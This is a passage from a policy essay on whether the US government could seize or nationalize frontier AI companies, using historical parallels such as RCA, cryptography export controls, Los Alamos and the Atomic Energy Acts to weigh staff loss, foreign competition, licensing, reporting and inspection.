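After the bill failed, most Navy officials gave up on public ownership and looked for a private company they could trust. Their immediate worry was the Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter of its time, which General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing. British Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 of them and wanted exclusive use. In April 1919 Hooper and Admiral William Bullard met General Electric's directors, appealed to their patriotism, and persuaded them to break off the sale. Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* describes how this left General Electric with an expensive machine and no buyer.

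The solution was a new American company that would use the alternators. General Electric negotiated to buy out the British shareholders of American Marconi. They sold in September 1919, partly because they expected that Congress might ban foreign control of American stations anyway, and the government did not have to pay for the purchase. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on October 17 and soon took over American Marconi's business and staff, one of whom recalled that only the name on the pay cheque changed.

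RCA's founding documents required all directors and officers to be American citizens and kept foreigners from voting more than 20 percent of the stock. They also allowed the government a part in the company's affairs. At the board's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative, and Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings. The government gained this light form of control without buying any stock, and the company had largely agreed to it in advance.

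Daniels had refused to sign a charter promising the Navy's help in getting RCA a legal monopoly, because he wanted to consult Congress. RCA still acquired great market power by pooling patents with other large companies. A few years later, the Federal Trade Commission reported that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the radio industry (Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*). When Federal Telegraph tried to build a radio link with China, RCA complained that this infringed its monopoly. The Navy, which had helped to create RCA, had to defend Federal against it. The Justice Department later brought an antitrust case, and in 1932 General Electric had to give up its stake in RCA. A government that picks one AI company as its trusted partner could later have similar trouble with it.

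By its own account, the Navy ran the wartime radio service well. The Navy's *Radio Telegraphy* reports that no ship is known to have waited for radio equipment, although winter storms wrecked most of the big Atlantic antennas in 1917–18. But the Navy's best station was one it had taken from Marconi and fitted with General Electric's alternator, and it had chosen to rely on existing firms' engineers instead of building its own organisation. When some firms hesitated to share their designs with a second supplier, officials got them to comply just by hinting that the government might take over their plants. The government returned the private stations to their owners on March 1, 1920, the same day it returned the railroads. The Navy kept the right to carry commercial messages in places without adequate private service, and Congress made this right permanent in 1927.

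### Cryptography and the limits of secrecy

An encryption method is a piece of mathematics, and anyone who understands it can write a program that uses it. A government that wants to control cryptography has no stations or tracks to take over, so it has to control what people publish and sell.

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Each person has a pair of mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. A customer can therefore safely send a card number to an online shop they have never dealt with.

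British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, proposed the idea by 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical ways to do it in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021). The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a method for agreeing on a key that was equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. Secrecy therefore kept Williamson's method from the public for only two years and Cocks's for four. When GCHQ released its papers, Diffie accepted that both groups had made the discovery, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

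GCHQ also got surprisingly little from its lead. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that its mathematicians did not see their discovery as a way to distribute keys, and did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He thinks they missed these uses because they were trying to secure a military, while the academics were thinking about businesses and private people who had never met. Even a secret laboratory with excellent mathematicians may miss uses that its employer does not need.

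The US government tried to stop some cryptography research done outside government. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if no public money paid for it, though the applicant can claim compensation. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained such orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and against a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months. An NSA employee had also warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export laws, but researchers published anyway. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that using these laws against academic papers would be unconstitutional. From the early 1980s, researchers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA for comment.

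The closest legal category is restricted data, which also covered private work. But most people who held atomic secrets in 1946 were already used to secrecy, whereas Davida had never agreed to it and had colleagues and journalists to support him.

The government had more success with products. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s they could easily export only software with short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home had

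$2^{128} \div 2^{40} = 2^{88} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$

times as many possibilities for an eavesdropper to try. Companies did not want to maintain two versions of everything, and many sold the weak version abroad or left strong encryption out altogether. This gave a government that could not ban cryptography at home some influence over what people used there.

The US government could not control free encryption software in the same way. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. In 1993 the government also introduced the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let officials obtain the keys with legal authority. Hardly anyone outside government bought it. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption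 products, and American companies argued that the export limits only cost them sales. Several courts were also considering whether source code was protected speech. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relented and let companies export strong encryption to most countries after a single technical review. Publicly available source code needed little more than a notice to the government, a rule that resembles the current treatment of open-weight AI models.

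The limits probably delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad by some years. Whether that was worthwhile depends partly on what the NSA read in the meantime, which it has not published. The limits also weakened security after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

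### The four cases beside the atomic monopoly

| Technology | Who built it | How the state took control | What the state paid | Service under control | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraphs | Private companies | Bought the companies under statute | Nearly £11 million, including extensions | Cheaper and much busier; persistent losses | 1870 to 1984 |
| US railroads | Private companies | Took possession in wartime | Guaranteed return; net loss of about $1.1 billion | Cleared wartime jams; costs rose | 26 months |
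| US radio | Private companies, with the Navy as main customer | Took possession in wartime, then bought patents and stations | About $3 million for the purchases | Reliable, but dependent on private engineers | About three years; Congress refused a permanent monopoly |
| Cryptography | Intelligence agencies and, separately, universities and companies | Secrecy orders and export licences | Almost nothing directly | Weaker products abroad; open research continued | Secrecy orders failed in 1978; export limits eased by 2000 |
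| Atomic energy | The government, through contractors | Kept its own plants under the 1946 Act | Little beyond what it had already spent | Produced weapons; no commercial power by 1954 | Reactors opened to licensees in 1954; weapons still closed |

Government control lasted where no private owner remained to take the business back. The British telegraph companies sold everything, and their shareholders put much of the money into undersea cables, which the government had left private. The American railroads kept their shareholders and their names, and the government was legally bound to return them by a set date after the war. American Marconi sold its coastal stations but remained a private company. This would matter for an AI company seized under the law that lets the President take possession of a plant and pay rent, because its owners would still be there to take it back.

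War alone does not explain which seizures lasted. The two that ended quickly did begin in wartime, when owners and voters accept things they would not accept in peace, and Britain bought its telegraphs in peacetime after a long public debate. But Canada nationalized the uranium company Eldorado during a war and kept it for more than four decades. The atomic monopoly also grew out of a war, and it outlasted the fighting because the bomb was as dangerous in 1946 as it had been in 1945. The railroads no longer seemed to need emergency management once the troops were home. A frightened Congress might similarly take over AI companies after an attack or an accident, then lose interest if nothing else happened for a year.

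Four cases cannot settle which of these explanations is right, and these four are not a random sample. All are well-documented attempts by governments to take control, in two countries with strong courts and legislatures. The sample omits technologies that governments never considered taking over, as well as seizures by dictatorships, which paid owners less and met less resistance. Choosing British coal, French banks and Mexican oil would have given more examples of nationalizations that lasted for decades. None of the four technologies was as destructive as a nuclear weapon, so the failure of Daniels's bill is poor evidence against Ben Thompson's prediction that a state will seize any technology powerful enough to rival the state's own power.

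The cases also differ in how fast the technology was changing, which may matter more for AI than whether there was a war. The Post Office could run the telegraphs for decades with equipment that improved gradually, and a locomotive ordered in 1918 was still useful in 1940. Radio changed faster. The Navy bought Federal's patents because the arc transmitter was one of the best machines available, but by the summer of 1920 it was clear that the industry would come to depend on vacuum tubes, which other companies controlled.

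## Whether a takeover would capture the people and the knowledge

A government that seized an AI company might end up like the US Navy after it bought Federal Telegraph's patents, with good machines that were becoming outdated. It would get working models, which might be all it wanted, but it is less clear that it could build the next ones or stop others from building them.

### The morning after a seizure

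Suppose Congress has passed a valid law, and officials take over a frontier AI company on a Monday.

| Asset | Can a law transfer it? | What the government has on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Models as good as they were on Monday |
| Code, training data and records of experiments | Yes, apart from material that belongs to others | The method, as far as staff wrote it down |
| Chips and data centres | Yes, but rented ones belong to other companies | Computers to run models and train new ones |
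| Staff | No | Whoever comes to work |
| Tacit knowledge | No | Whatever the remaining staff know and will share |
| Customers | Existing contracts only | Revenue until customers cancel |
| Reputation | The name and trademarks only | A famous brand with a new owner |

The government could not force the staff to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour and American courts will not order an employee to keep working. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade secret law would bar departing researchers from taking files, but they could still use their general skill and judgement in their next jobs.

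Much of that judgement is tacit knowledge, know-how that people have not fully written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), a former technical employee of a frontier company, who writes as jhallard, describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody can explain and training runs that disappoint until researchers examine them in detail. Officials could learn from the company's records which settings the researchers chose, but would be less likely to learn why an experienced person distrusted the alternatives. jhallard adds that a rival laboratory could use seized chips at once, but might struggle to use improvements designed for another company's models.

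Monday's weights might serve the government for years if it only wanted to search documents on a classified network, but they would not keep it at the frontier for long. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on its index of AI ability in September, against 30 for the company's previous full-sized model, which was a little over seven months older. Google's progress was less sudden than that gap suggests, because one of its smaller Flash models had already reached 41. But a government that had seized the older full-sized model and not improved it would have been 11 points behind the cheaper Flash model and 23 behind the new one.

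### How a seized company might decay

The rest of jhallard's essay is a thought experiment about what might follow the real dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In it, the government obtains an existing Claude model on its own terms, but the model becomes outdated, so officials demand the newest one. The new model refuses work that looks like targeting or domestic surveillance, because Anthropic trained the refusals into the weights. After a legal fight, the government compels the company to train them out.

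Nobody resigns at first, but staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and retraining the model takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with safety researchers. Managers have to reorganise their teams, which slows work unrelated to the government.

Investors notice and become reluctant to put up more money. The company has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so the government guarantees its debts and gets board seats in return. The government also requires security clearances, which divide the staff into people who can discuss the classified work and people who can't. The shares fall, and employees who had stayed for the money leave too. Customers go elsewhere, and the company loses the feedback it used to improve its models. The government ends up controlling a company that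 is no longer at the frontier.

Good models attract users, whose feedback and money help produce better models. Better models also write better code, which speeds up the company's own research. jhallard thinks each of these loops can run backwards, which would make the company's decline feed on itself.

This is plausible, but it requires a long chain of events. The step about investors has already been partly tested. In jhallard's story, the threat of government involvement is enough to leave the company short of money. In reality, Anthropic's record share sale went ahead despite the Pentagon's blacklisting and the suspension of Fable 5. However, the government did not force Anthropic to retrain a model, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the researchers would have stayed if it had.

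OpenAI provides better evidence about staff. Its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. A government that appointed a new board could face the same problem. But Microsoft had offered those employees jobs, and jhallard's story also leaves rival companies free to hire. If the government took over all the leading American companies at once, their researchers would have few comparable employers left in the country. A full monopoly might keep more of its staff than the seizure of a single company, though it would cost much more and some of the staff are rich enough to retire.

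Meta's experience shows that money can't easily replace a working team. jhallard notes that Meta hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI for tens of millions of dollars each, but had not rejoined the leaders by early 2026. This is weaker evidence about a seizure, because the government would start with a team that already worked. The most useful evidence would come from a company that changed hands against its employees' wishes. Outsiders could count how many senior researchers left within a year and compare the company's later models with those of competitors that hadn't changed hands.

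### Los Alamos loses its staff

The government already owned the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos when the war ended, so no owner had a reason to resist. The laboratory still lost most of the people who had made it work. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) lists eight wartime leaders of the laboratory's technical divisions, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. All eight left between November 1, 1945 and February 8, 1946. Robert Oppenheimer had stepped down as director in October. His successor, Norris Bradbury, agreed to serve for six months and expected the staff to shrink to about a third of its wartime size.

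Universities were offering scientists higher salaries, and students wanted to finish their degrees. A severe water shortage that winter drove out others who already disliked living there. Nobody could tell the staff what the laboratory was for. One group wanted to abandon it and leave it as a monument, another wanted only peaceful research, and a third thought it had to keep making weapons.

The government did have legal power over about 1,600 of the staff, young scientists and technicians in the Army who could not simply resign. Truslow and Smith write that after the war most of the enlisted men felt "complete apathy and indifference" to the laboratory's work and wanted only to go home. This is about as close as the United States has come to conscripting a research laboratory, and it suggests that jhallard is right to worry about employees who stay but stop trying.

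The departures soon affected the weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, the Army concluded that Los Alamos had lost, at least temporarily, the ability to keep the implosion bomb ready for war. This was the Nagasaki design, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The Army fell back on the simpler Hiroshima design, although it wasted uranium-235. The government still had the drawings and plutonium for the implosion bomb, but it was short of people who had experience making it.

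Stored bombs needed attention as well. The implosion bomb used polonium to start its chain reaction, and half of any quantity of polonium decays in 138 days. After a year, the share left is

$2^{-365/138} \approx 0.16$,

or about 16 percent. The reactors at Hanford that made the polonium were themselves wearing out, and the Army shut one down in March 1946 to save it for later. If production had stopped, the existing bombs could have become useless within months. The first atomic arsenal was therefore more like a frontier model than it seems, since it also lost its value quickly unless skilled people kept renewing it.

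The laboratory could still repeat what it had done before. In July 1946 it exploded two implosion bombs at Bikini, a Pacific atoll, and they performed almost exactly like the wartime ones. The tests occupied about 150 people, an eighth of the staff, for nearly nine months, and almost stopped the division that engineered the bombs from developing new designs. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, reports that by February 1947 Oppenheimer understood there had been "no real exploration of new weapons" since September 1945. An AI company that lost much of its staff might similarly keep its existing models running but fail to produce better ones.

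The comparison with a seizure is imperfect, because these scientists left at the end of a war they had joined to help win, and many had university posts waiting. AI researchers have mostly chosen their companies as a career, so they may be slower to leave. If they did leave, the damage could be worse, because they could be working for a competitor the following week, while a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1945 had no other American bomb maker to join.

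### How the Commission rebuilt the laboratory

Bradbury began with pay. Wartime salary rules kept the laboratory from matching other employers, so managers waived them case by case until a new scale took effect in February 1946. The laboratory offered competent soldiers civilian jobs, and often a quicker discharge, if they promised to stay for at least six months. It also announced that from September it would stop paying for most people's journeys home, which forced the undecided to choose whether to stay.

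Many of the scientists who had left Los Alamos were willing to return as consultants. Fifty-seven outsiders, including consultants and staff from the project's other laboratories, attended a conference there in August 1946. In a 1954 statement reprinted in Los Alamos Science (1983), Bradbury said the laboratory had grown from 1,200 employees in 1946 to 3,000. He was defending the laboratory against a hostile book, so he had strong reason to praise it, but Truslow and Smith support his starting figure. They put 150 people at an eighth of the staff, which implies a total of 1,200.

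When the Commission took over in January 1947, the laboratory was "but a shell of the wartime organization", as Hewlett and Duncan put it. The Commission's scientific advisers decided that reviving it should come first. Some doubted that Bradbury had the stature for the job, but he led the laboratory until 1970.

The Commission also tried to make the weapons depend less on a few gifted people. The Atomic Energy Commission (1948) described the wartime bombs as "literally laboratory products", which the scientists who conceived them had largely built and assembled by hand. In 1947 it began to standardise components, write storage and handling instructions, and organise regular production. This turned some of the scientists' tacit knowledge into procedures others could follow. In the spring of 1948 the Commission tested new designs in the Pacific, and the results let it double its small stockpile.

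The government had to persuade companies too. DuPont was determined to leave Hanford, and the government could not make it stay. General Electric agreed to take over the plant under a contract that also let it build and operate a government-owned laboratory near its base in Schenectady. It could use the laboratory to work on atomic power. A government that wanted Google or Amazon to operate seized AI data centres might have to offer a similar incentive.

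Government procedures made recovery harder. The Commission's security officer expected FBI background checks to take four weeks, but they soon took six or more. In March 1947 an official stopped the physicist Eugene Wigner's reactor experiment at Oak Ridge because the laboratory had not sent in a written plan for approval. Wigner was furious, and approval took two weeks. The rule had a good purpose, since a similar experiment at Los Alamos had recently killed a scientist. But Hewlett and Duncan report that the quarrel shook confidence in the laboratory's future, and it shows how a government can lose the goodwill of people it needs even by enforcing a sensible rule.

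The recovery shows that a state can rebuild a demoralised laboratory. It took about 32 months, from the end of the war to the 1948 tests, which is more than four times the interval between the two Google models that scored 30 and 53. The Commission could tolerate the delay because nobody else had a bomb yet. An AI company that took as long to recover would probably be several models behind its competitors.

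### What changes if AI does the research

All this assumes that a frontier company depends on people who can leave. jhallard points out that the companies are trying hard to end that dependence. If AI takes over support work, then programming, then much of the research, a company might depend on 15 executives instead of 200 irreplaceable researchers. Governments know how to pressure executives by replacing them, holding them personally liable or taking seats on the company's board.

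Seizure would then be far more effective. The model would do much of the work that research staff do now, and officials could take its weights and the computers that run it. They could run thousands of copies to work on its successor. The company's code and internal messages would also be more useful, because the model could search all of them for the reasons behind old decisions.

How close AI companies are to fully automating their research remains disputed. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI systems were increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and that some observers expected full automation to follow. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. AI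 wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

To see what that figure could mean, suppose the other 12 percent of changes took no time at all and the rest took as long as before. Coding would then go faster by a factor of

$1 \div 0.88 \approx 1.14$,

or about 14 percent. The real gain in coding is probably larger, because AI also helps with the changes that people steer. But coding is only part of research, and a company that needs people for seven-eighths of its code changes would struggle if most of them left.

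A month later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark does not flatly contradict the October finding, since AI can contribute a great deal while people still set the pace. The October report deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment, while an executive in an interview has a reason to make progress sound fast. But companies also have a reason to play down acceleration in safety reports, because a finding of rapid self-improvement would bring demands for stronger safeguards.

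An AI company could test how much its staff's tacit knowledge matters by giving its weights, code and computers to competent engineers who had not worked on them, and measuring how long they took to match its next model. A government could probably manage without the original staff if the engineers needed only a few weeks, but if they were still behind after a year, the tacit knowledge would be worth more than the weights.

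jhallard thinks a patient government might wait for automation to weaken the researchers' position, then take control without driving away anyone it needed. This would solve the staffing problem but make others worse. A company that could improve its models with hardly any people might be worth far more than it is today. It might also be better able to resist a takeover, which is why the security argument favours acting early. Officials would be waiting for the very capability that they feared in private hands.

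### Foreign staff, investors and data centres

A government that captured a working company, with or without its staff, would still not have the technology to itself. Many of the people who understand frontier AI are foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degrees in China, 37 percent in the United States, and the remaining quarter elsewhere. First degrees are only a rough guide to citizenship, and the study counted universities as well as companies.

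jhallard notes that many employees of frontier companies need visas, so officials could pressure them through renewals and exemptions. This works only on people who want to stay in the United States. A researcher who loses a visa, or fails a security check, can take the same skills to a laboratory in London, Toronto or Beijing.

British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, and Truslow and Smith record that one of them, William Penney, served with its team at the Bikini tests. The 1946 Act then ended most of the cooperation between the two countries and kept American files out of British hands, but it could not remove what Penney had learned. He went home and led Britain's own bomb project, which tested its first weapon in October 1952.

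Foreigners also own parts of the companies. The Japanese firm SoftBank held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's investors included the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. The American Constitution would entitle foreign owners, like citizens, to just compensation. Singapore's fund might also have a claim under the country's trade agreement with the United States, which covers expropriation. A takeover could therefore cause disputes with governments whose help the United States would want in keeping the technology away from rivals.

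Some of the staff and physical assets are abroad too. Google DeepMind is based in London, where many of its researchers live. Congress could order Google to hand over DeepMind's weights, but it could not make the London staff work for an American agency, and British ministers can block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which American officials could not seize without help from the local authorities.

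The American government could still take over most of the computers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent. The estimate covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, but it suggests that the government could capture hardware much more completely than it could capture people. Current records of where companies train their largest models, and of their senior researchers' citizenship, would show how much of each frontier company lies beyond American control.

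### Why a national monopoly would not be a monopoly of the technology

A 1946 document in the State Department's published records predicted that American preeminence in atomic weapons "will wane with the passage of time". The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, about 49 months after the first American test. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *after the war* (2023) recounts that the American government discovered the Soviet test by collecting radioactive debris from the air.

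The 1946 Act gave the government control of atomic energy inside the United States, but it did not apply to the Soviet project. The Soviet Union had its own capable physicists and the same pre-war literature. It also had spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team at Los Alamos, who passed on details of the implosion bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The hardest part to copy was the industrial plant, which took the Soviet Union years to build.

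American AI companies have a much shorter lead. jhallard put it at about seven months over Chinese laboratories in early 2026, a seventh of the time the atomic monopoly lasted. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them and the leading American models is probably at least that long. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run these models, so getting one doesn't require a spy. Much of the research behind them is also public, and the American government had little success in stopping academics from publishing even on cryptography.

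Seven months can be a large difference in ability, as the scores of Google's two models show. But the lead would last only if the companies at the front kept moving. Suppose a takeover slowed the American companies to a fraction *s* of their former speed, while foreign laboratories continued at the pace the leaders used to set. The foreigners would catch up after

$7 \div (1 - s)$ months.

If American progress slowed to three-quarters speed, the lead would last 28 months. At half speed it would last 14 months, and if progress stopped, it would last seven. If progress stopped for as long as Los Alamos took to recover, foreign laboratories would end up about two years ahead.

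Foreign laboratories might not keep up that pace alone. They learn from American publications and can train their own models on the answers that American models give. If a state monopoly closed both sources, they might slow down too, and the lead could last longer. They would still need advanced chips, which are harder to obtain than weights. But American researchers who left for foreign laboratories would speed them up.

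China's government faces a similar problem. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to the state's computers. Chinese policy documents accordingly emphasise attracting talent and reforming pay. If both countries nationalized their laboratories and both slowed down, perhaps neither would gain much on the other, but open-weight models from elsewhere could catch up with them.

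AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that treating AI like nuclear technology inflates expectations. That warning applies to a plan to keep frontier AI inside one country, but testing could measure how serious the problem is. Independent testers could give the best American, Chinese and open-weight models the same tasks every month and record how far each group trailed the leader. If the followers fell further behind whenever American companies restricted access to their models, a closed monopoly might protect the lead for a while. If the gap stayed the same despite the restrictions, foreign laboratories could already advance without American help.

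## Which parts of the 1946 system could be applied to AI

A government that doubted it could keep a seized company's researchers might still want much of what the 1946 Act provided. The Act combined several separable arrangements, and Congress could copy some of them for AI without taking the companies from their shareholders. The questions for each arrangement are whether it worked only because the state already owned the technology, what an AI version would look like, and what drawbacks that version would have.

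### A government laboratory run by a company

The government could use contractor operation for AI without taking anything from a private owner. It would need to own the site, but it could build a new data centre, hire an AI company to run it, and own whatever the company trained there, much as it owned the plutonium that DuPont made at Hanford.

Secret data is a likely reason for the government to start owning AI models. MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reports that versions of commercial models might learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which could then become embedded in the models. A company could not sell such a model to the public, so it would lose little if the government owned the weights and the computers.

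Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much larger version, in which the United States, its allies and the companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment gradually, and then bring in the remaining projects. The early stages need only willing partners and money, but Belfield expects a frontier data centre in 2030 to use about five gigawatts of power and require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Bringing in the remaining projects would raise the problem of ownership again, because if a company refused to join, the government would have to buy it out, forbid it to train frontier models, or leave it outside.

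An AI contractor would also have a conflict of interest that DuPont did not. DuPont had no atomic business and did not want one, so it lost little by giving up its patents. An AI company would use the same methods in the government's laboratory and in its own products. It would have a reason to withhold its best ideas if the government claimed every improvement, but if the company kept the improvements, taxpayers would be paying for its commercial research. Britain's wartime contracts suggest a compromise, since they gave the state the atomic results and let industry use the same inventions for other purposes. An AI contract could similarly give the government the weights and leave general training methods with the company.

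An opinion piece summarised by OODA Loop rejects the Commission as a model for AI because the government put weapons ahead of electricity, which the piece argues might otherwise have become almost free. The Commission did put weapons first, but the claim about nearly free power is hard to believe, because companies have been able to own reactors since 1954 and their electricity has never been close to free. The objection is also stronger against a monopoly than against contractor operation, because a government laboratory that worked alongside private ones would not stop anyone from selling AI to the public.

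### Licences and the law of 1954

The 1946 Act provided for licences to use atomic energy, but the state owned so much that there was little to license. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors today, calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly" and says the Cold War calculations behind it later led officials to reverse the policy. In February 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower told Congress that many of the old restrictions were "inconsistent with the nuclear realities of 1954".

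The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors with a licence, see restricted data in specific categories if they followed the Commission's security rules, and patent more of their inventions. Courts could review licensing decisions. According to the reference entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, the Commission still kept title to the fissionable material until Congress revised the law in 1964. Companies therefore owned their reactors but leased the fuel. Weapons stayed closed to private firms throughout.

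The government stopped requiring state ownership of nuclear plants in 1954 and of nuclear fuel in 1964. The licensing system survived both changes, which is good evidence that licensing does not depend on state ownership. Owning the fuel did give officials extra leverage over licensees, and an AI regulator would not have that leverage unless the government also owned the chips.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies into a business that had always been closed to them, so they had reason to accept its conditions. A licence for frontier AI would impose conditions on a business that companies already have, so they would be more likely to fight it in court.

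Belfield suggests that companies could begin by notifying the government before a very large training run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. The usual threshold for such a run in 2024 was $10^{26}$ computing operations, five times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher draw a related comparison with nuclear reactors, which need one permission for construction and another for operation. An AI law could likewise license training and release separately. A training licence would cover a powerful model that a company meant to use only internally, which a release licence would miss.

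The First Amendment would be one obstacle. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the training code that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, because weights are machine instructions that people cannot read as an argument. They rely partly on a 1990s encryption case that never became binding precedent, so the question remains open. Even if courts protected weights, a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and required the government to justify each refusal.

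Congress would also have to pass a law before an agency could license frontier AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing frontier AI is such a question, and they think the Defense Production Act is too weak a basis for it.

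Ordinary rule-making might be too slow as well. By their account, White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. The total could be

$90 + 60 + 90 = 240$ days,

or about eight months, without counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Google took a little over seven months to get from one full-sized Gemini model to the next. A separate approval for collecting information from ten or more companies can take 208 days by Mark and Scher's count, or 268 if one includes the final review on their own list.

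One proposal is for Congress to exempt an AI agency from rulemaking procedures such as public comment. That would save time, but public comment is how outsiders learn about a rule before it takes effect, and critics of the 2026 release controls complained most about the controls' secrecy. Congress could instead write the main standards into the law and let the agency use a faster process only to change technical thresholds.

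### Reporting and inspection

The 1946 Act imposed some duties that did not depend on state ownership. It let the Commission demand records from private researchers and licensees and inspect their work. It also required private inventors to report inventions useful for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, generally within 60 days, unless they applied for a patent.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes reporting rules for a government laboratory, and these would work equally well for private companies. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a specified list, and whenever its "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power, grew by a set multiple. In 2025 OpenAI's own rules called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and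 Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. A government that wanted comparable warnings from all three would have to set a common multiple.

For warnings that could not wait for a scheduled report, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the system that American intelligence agencies use for urgent threats. In its first year, that system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

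Inspectors could also check the computers. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is secretly busy with a training run will not answer in time, and the auditor learns only that it is busy. Suppose a company reports that a group of chips is idle while it uses 5 percent of them for an unreported run. If the auditor challenges 100 of the chips at random, the chance of missing every busy one is

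$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$,

or less than 1 percent. The method is weaker if the company admits that the chips are busy but lies about what they are doing. It also reveals nothing about a data centre that the auditor does not know exists.

Reporting requirements would disrupt AI companies less than any other part of the 1946 system, because companies could keep selling while they complied. But inspectors would see trade secrets worth billions of dollars, and a careless one could leak them. Inspectors may also need a warrant to enter a business without its owner's consent, unless courts treat AI as a closely regulated industry. Their job would be harder than that of atomic inspectors, who could weigh plutonium. AI inspectors would have to test a model to discover its abilities, and a test can miss an ability that a better question would have revealed.

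### Secrets that private people create

Restricted data is secret as soon as anyone produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Most American secrets begin instead when an official classifies a document.

Senator McMahon's first bill would have let anyone share basic science while allowing the Commission to restrict technical information. The senators dropped this distinction in the spring of 1946, after news of Soviet spying, and put everything on the listed subjects into one category, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

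Energy Department officials told the House committee that merely possessing restricted data was not a crime, and that private researchers with no access to secrets did not have to submit their work for review. The government therefore usually has to hear about a private discovery before it can stop the researcher from sharing it. It has occasionally classified private work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites former and serving officials who recalled such decisions about a laser method of separating isotopes and about laser fusion research at the company KMS Fusion.

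The main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance who had taken five undergraduate science courses, spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing people who worked on the bomb. He worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from these interviews and published material, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly. He and his editors thought secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons. In March the magazine sent a draft to the Energy Department, which asked it not to publish. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

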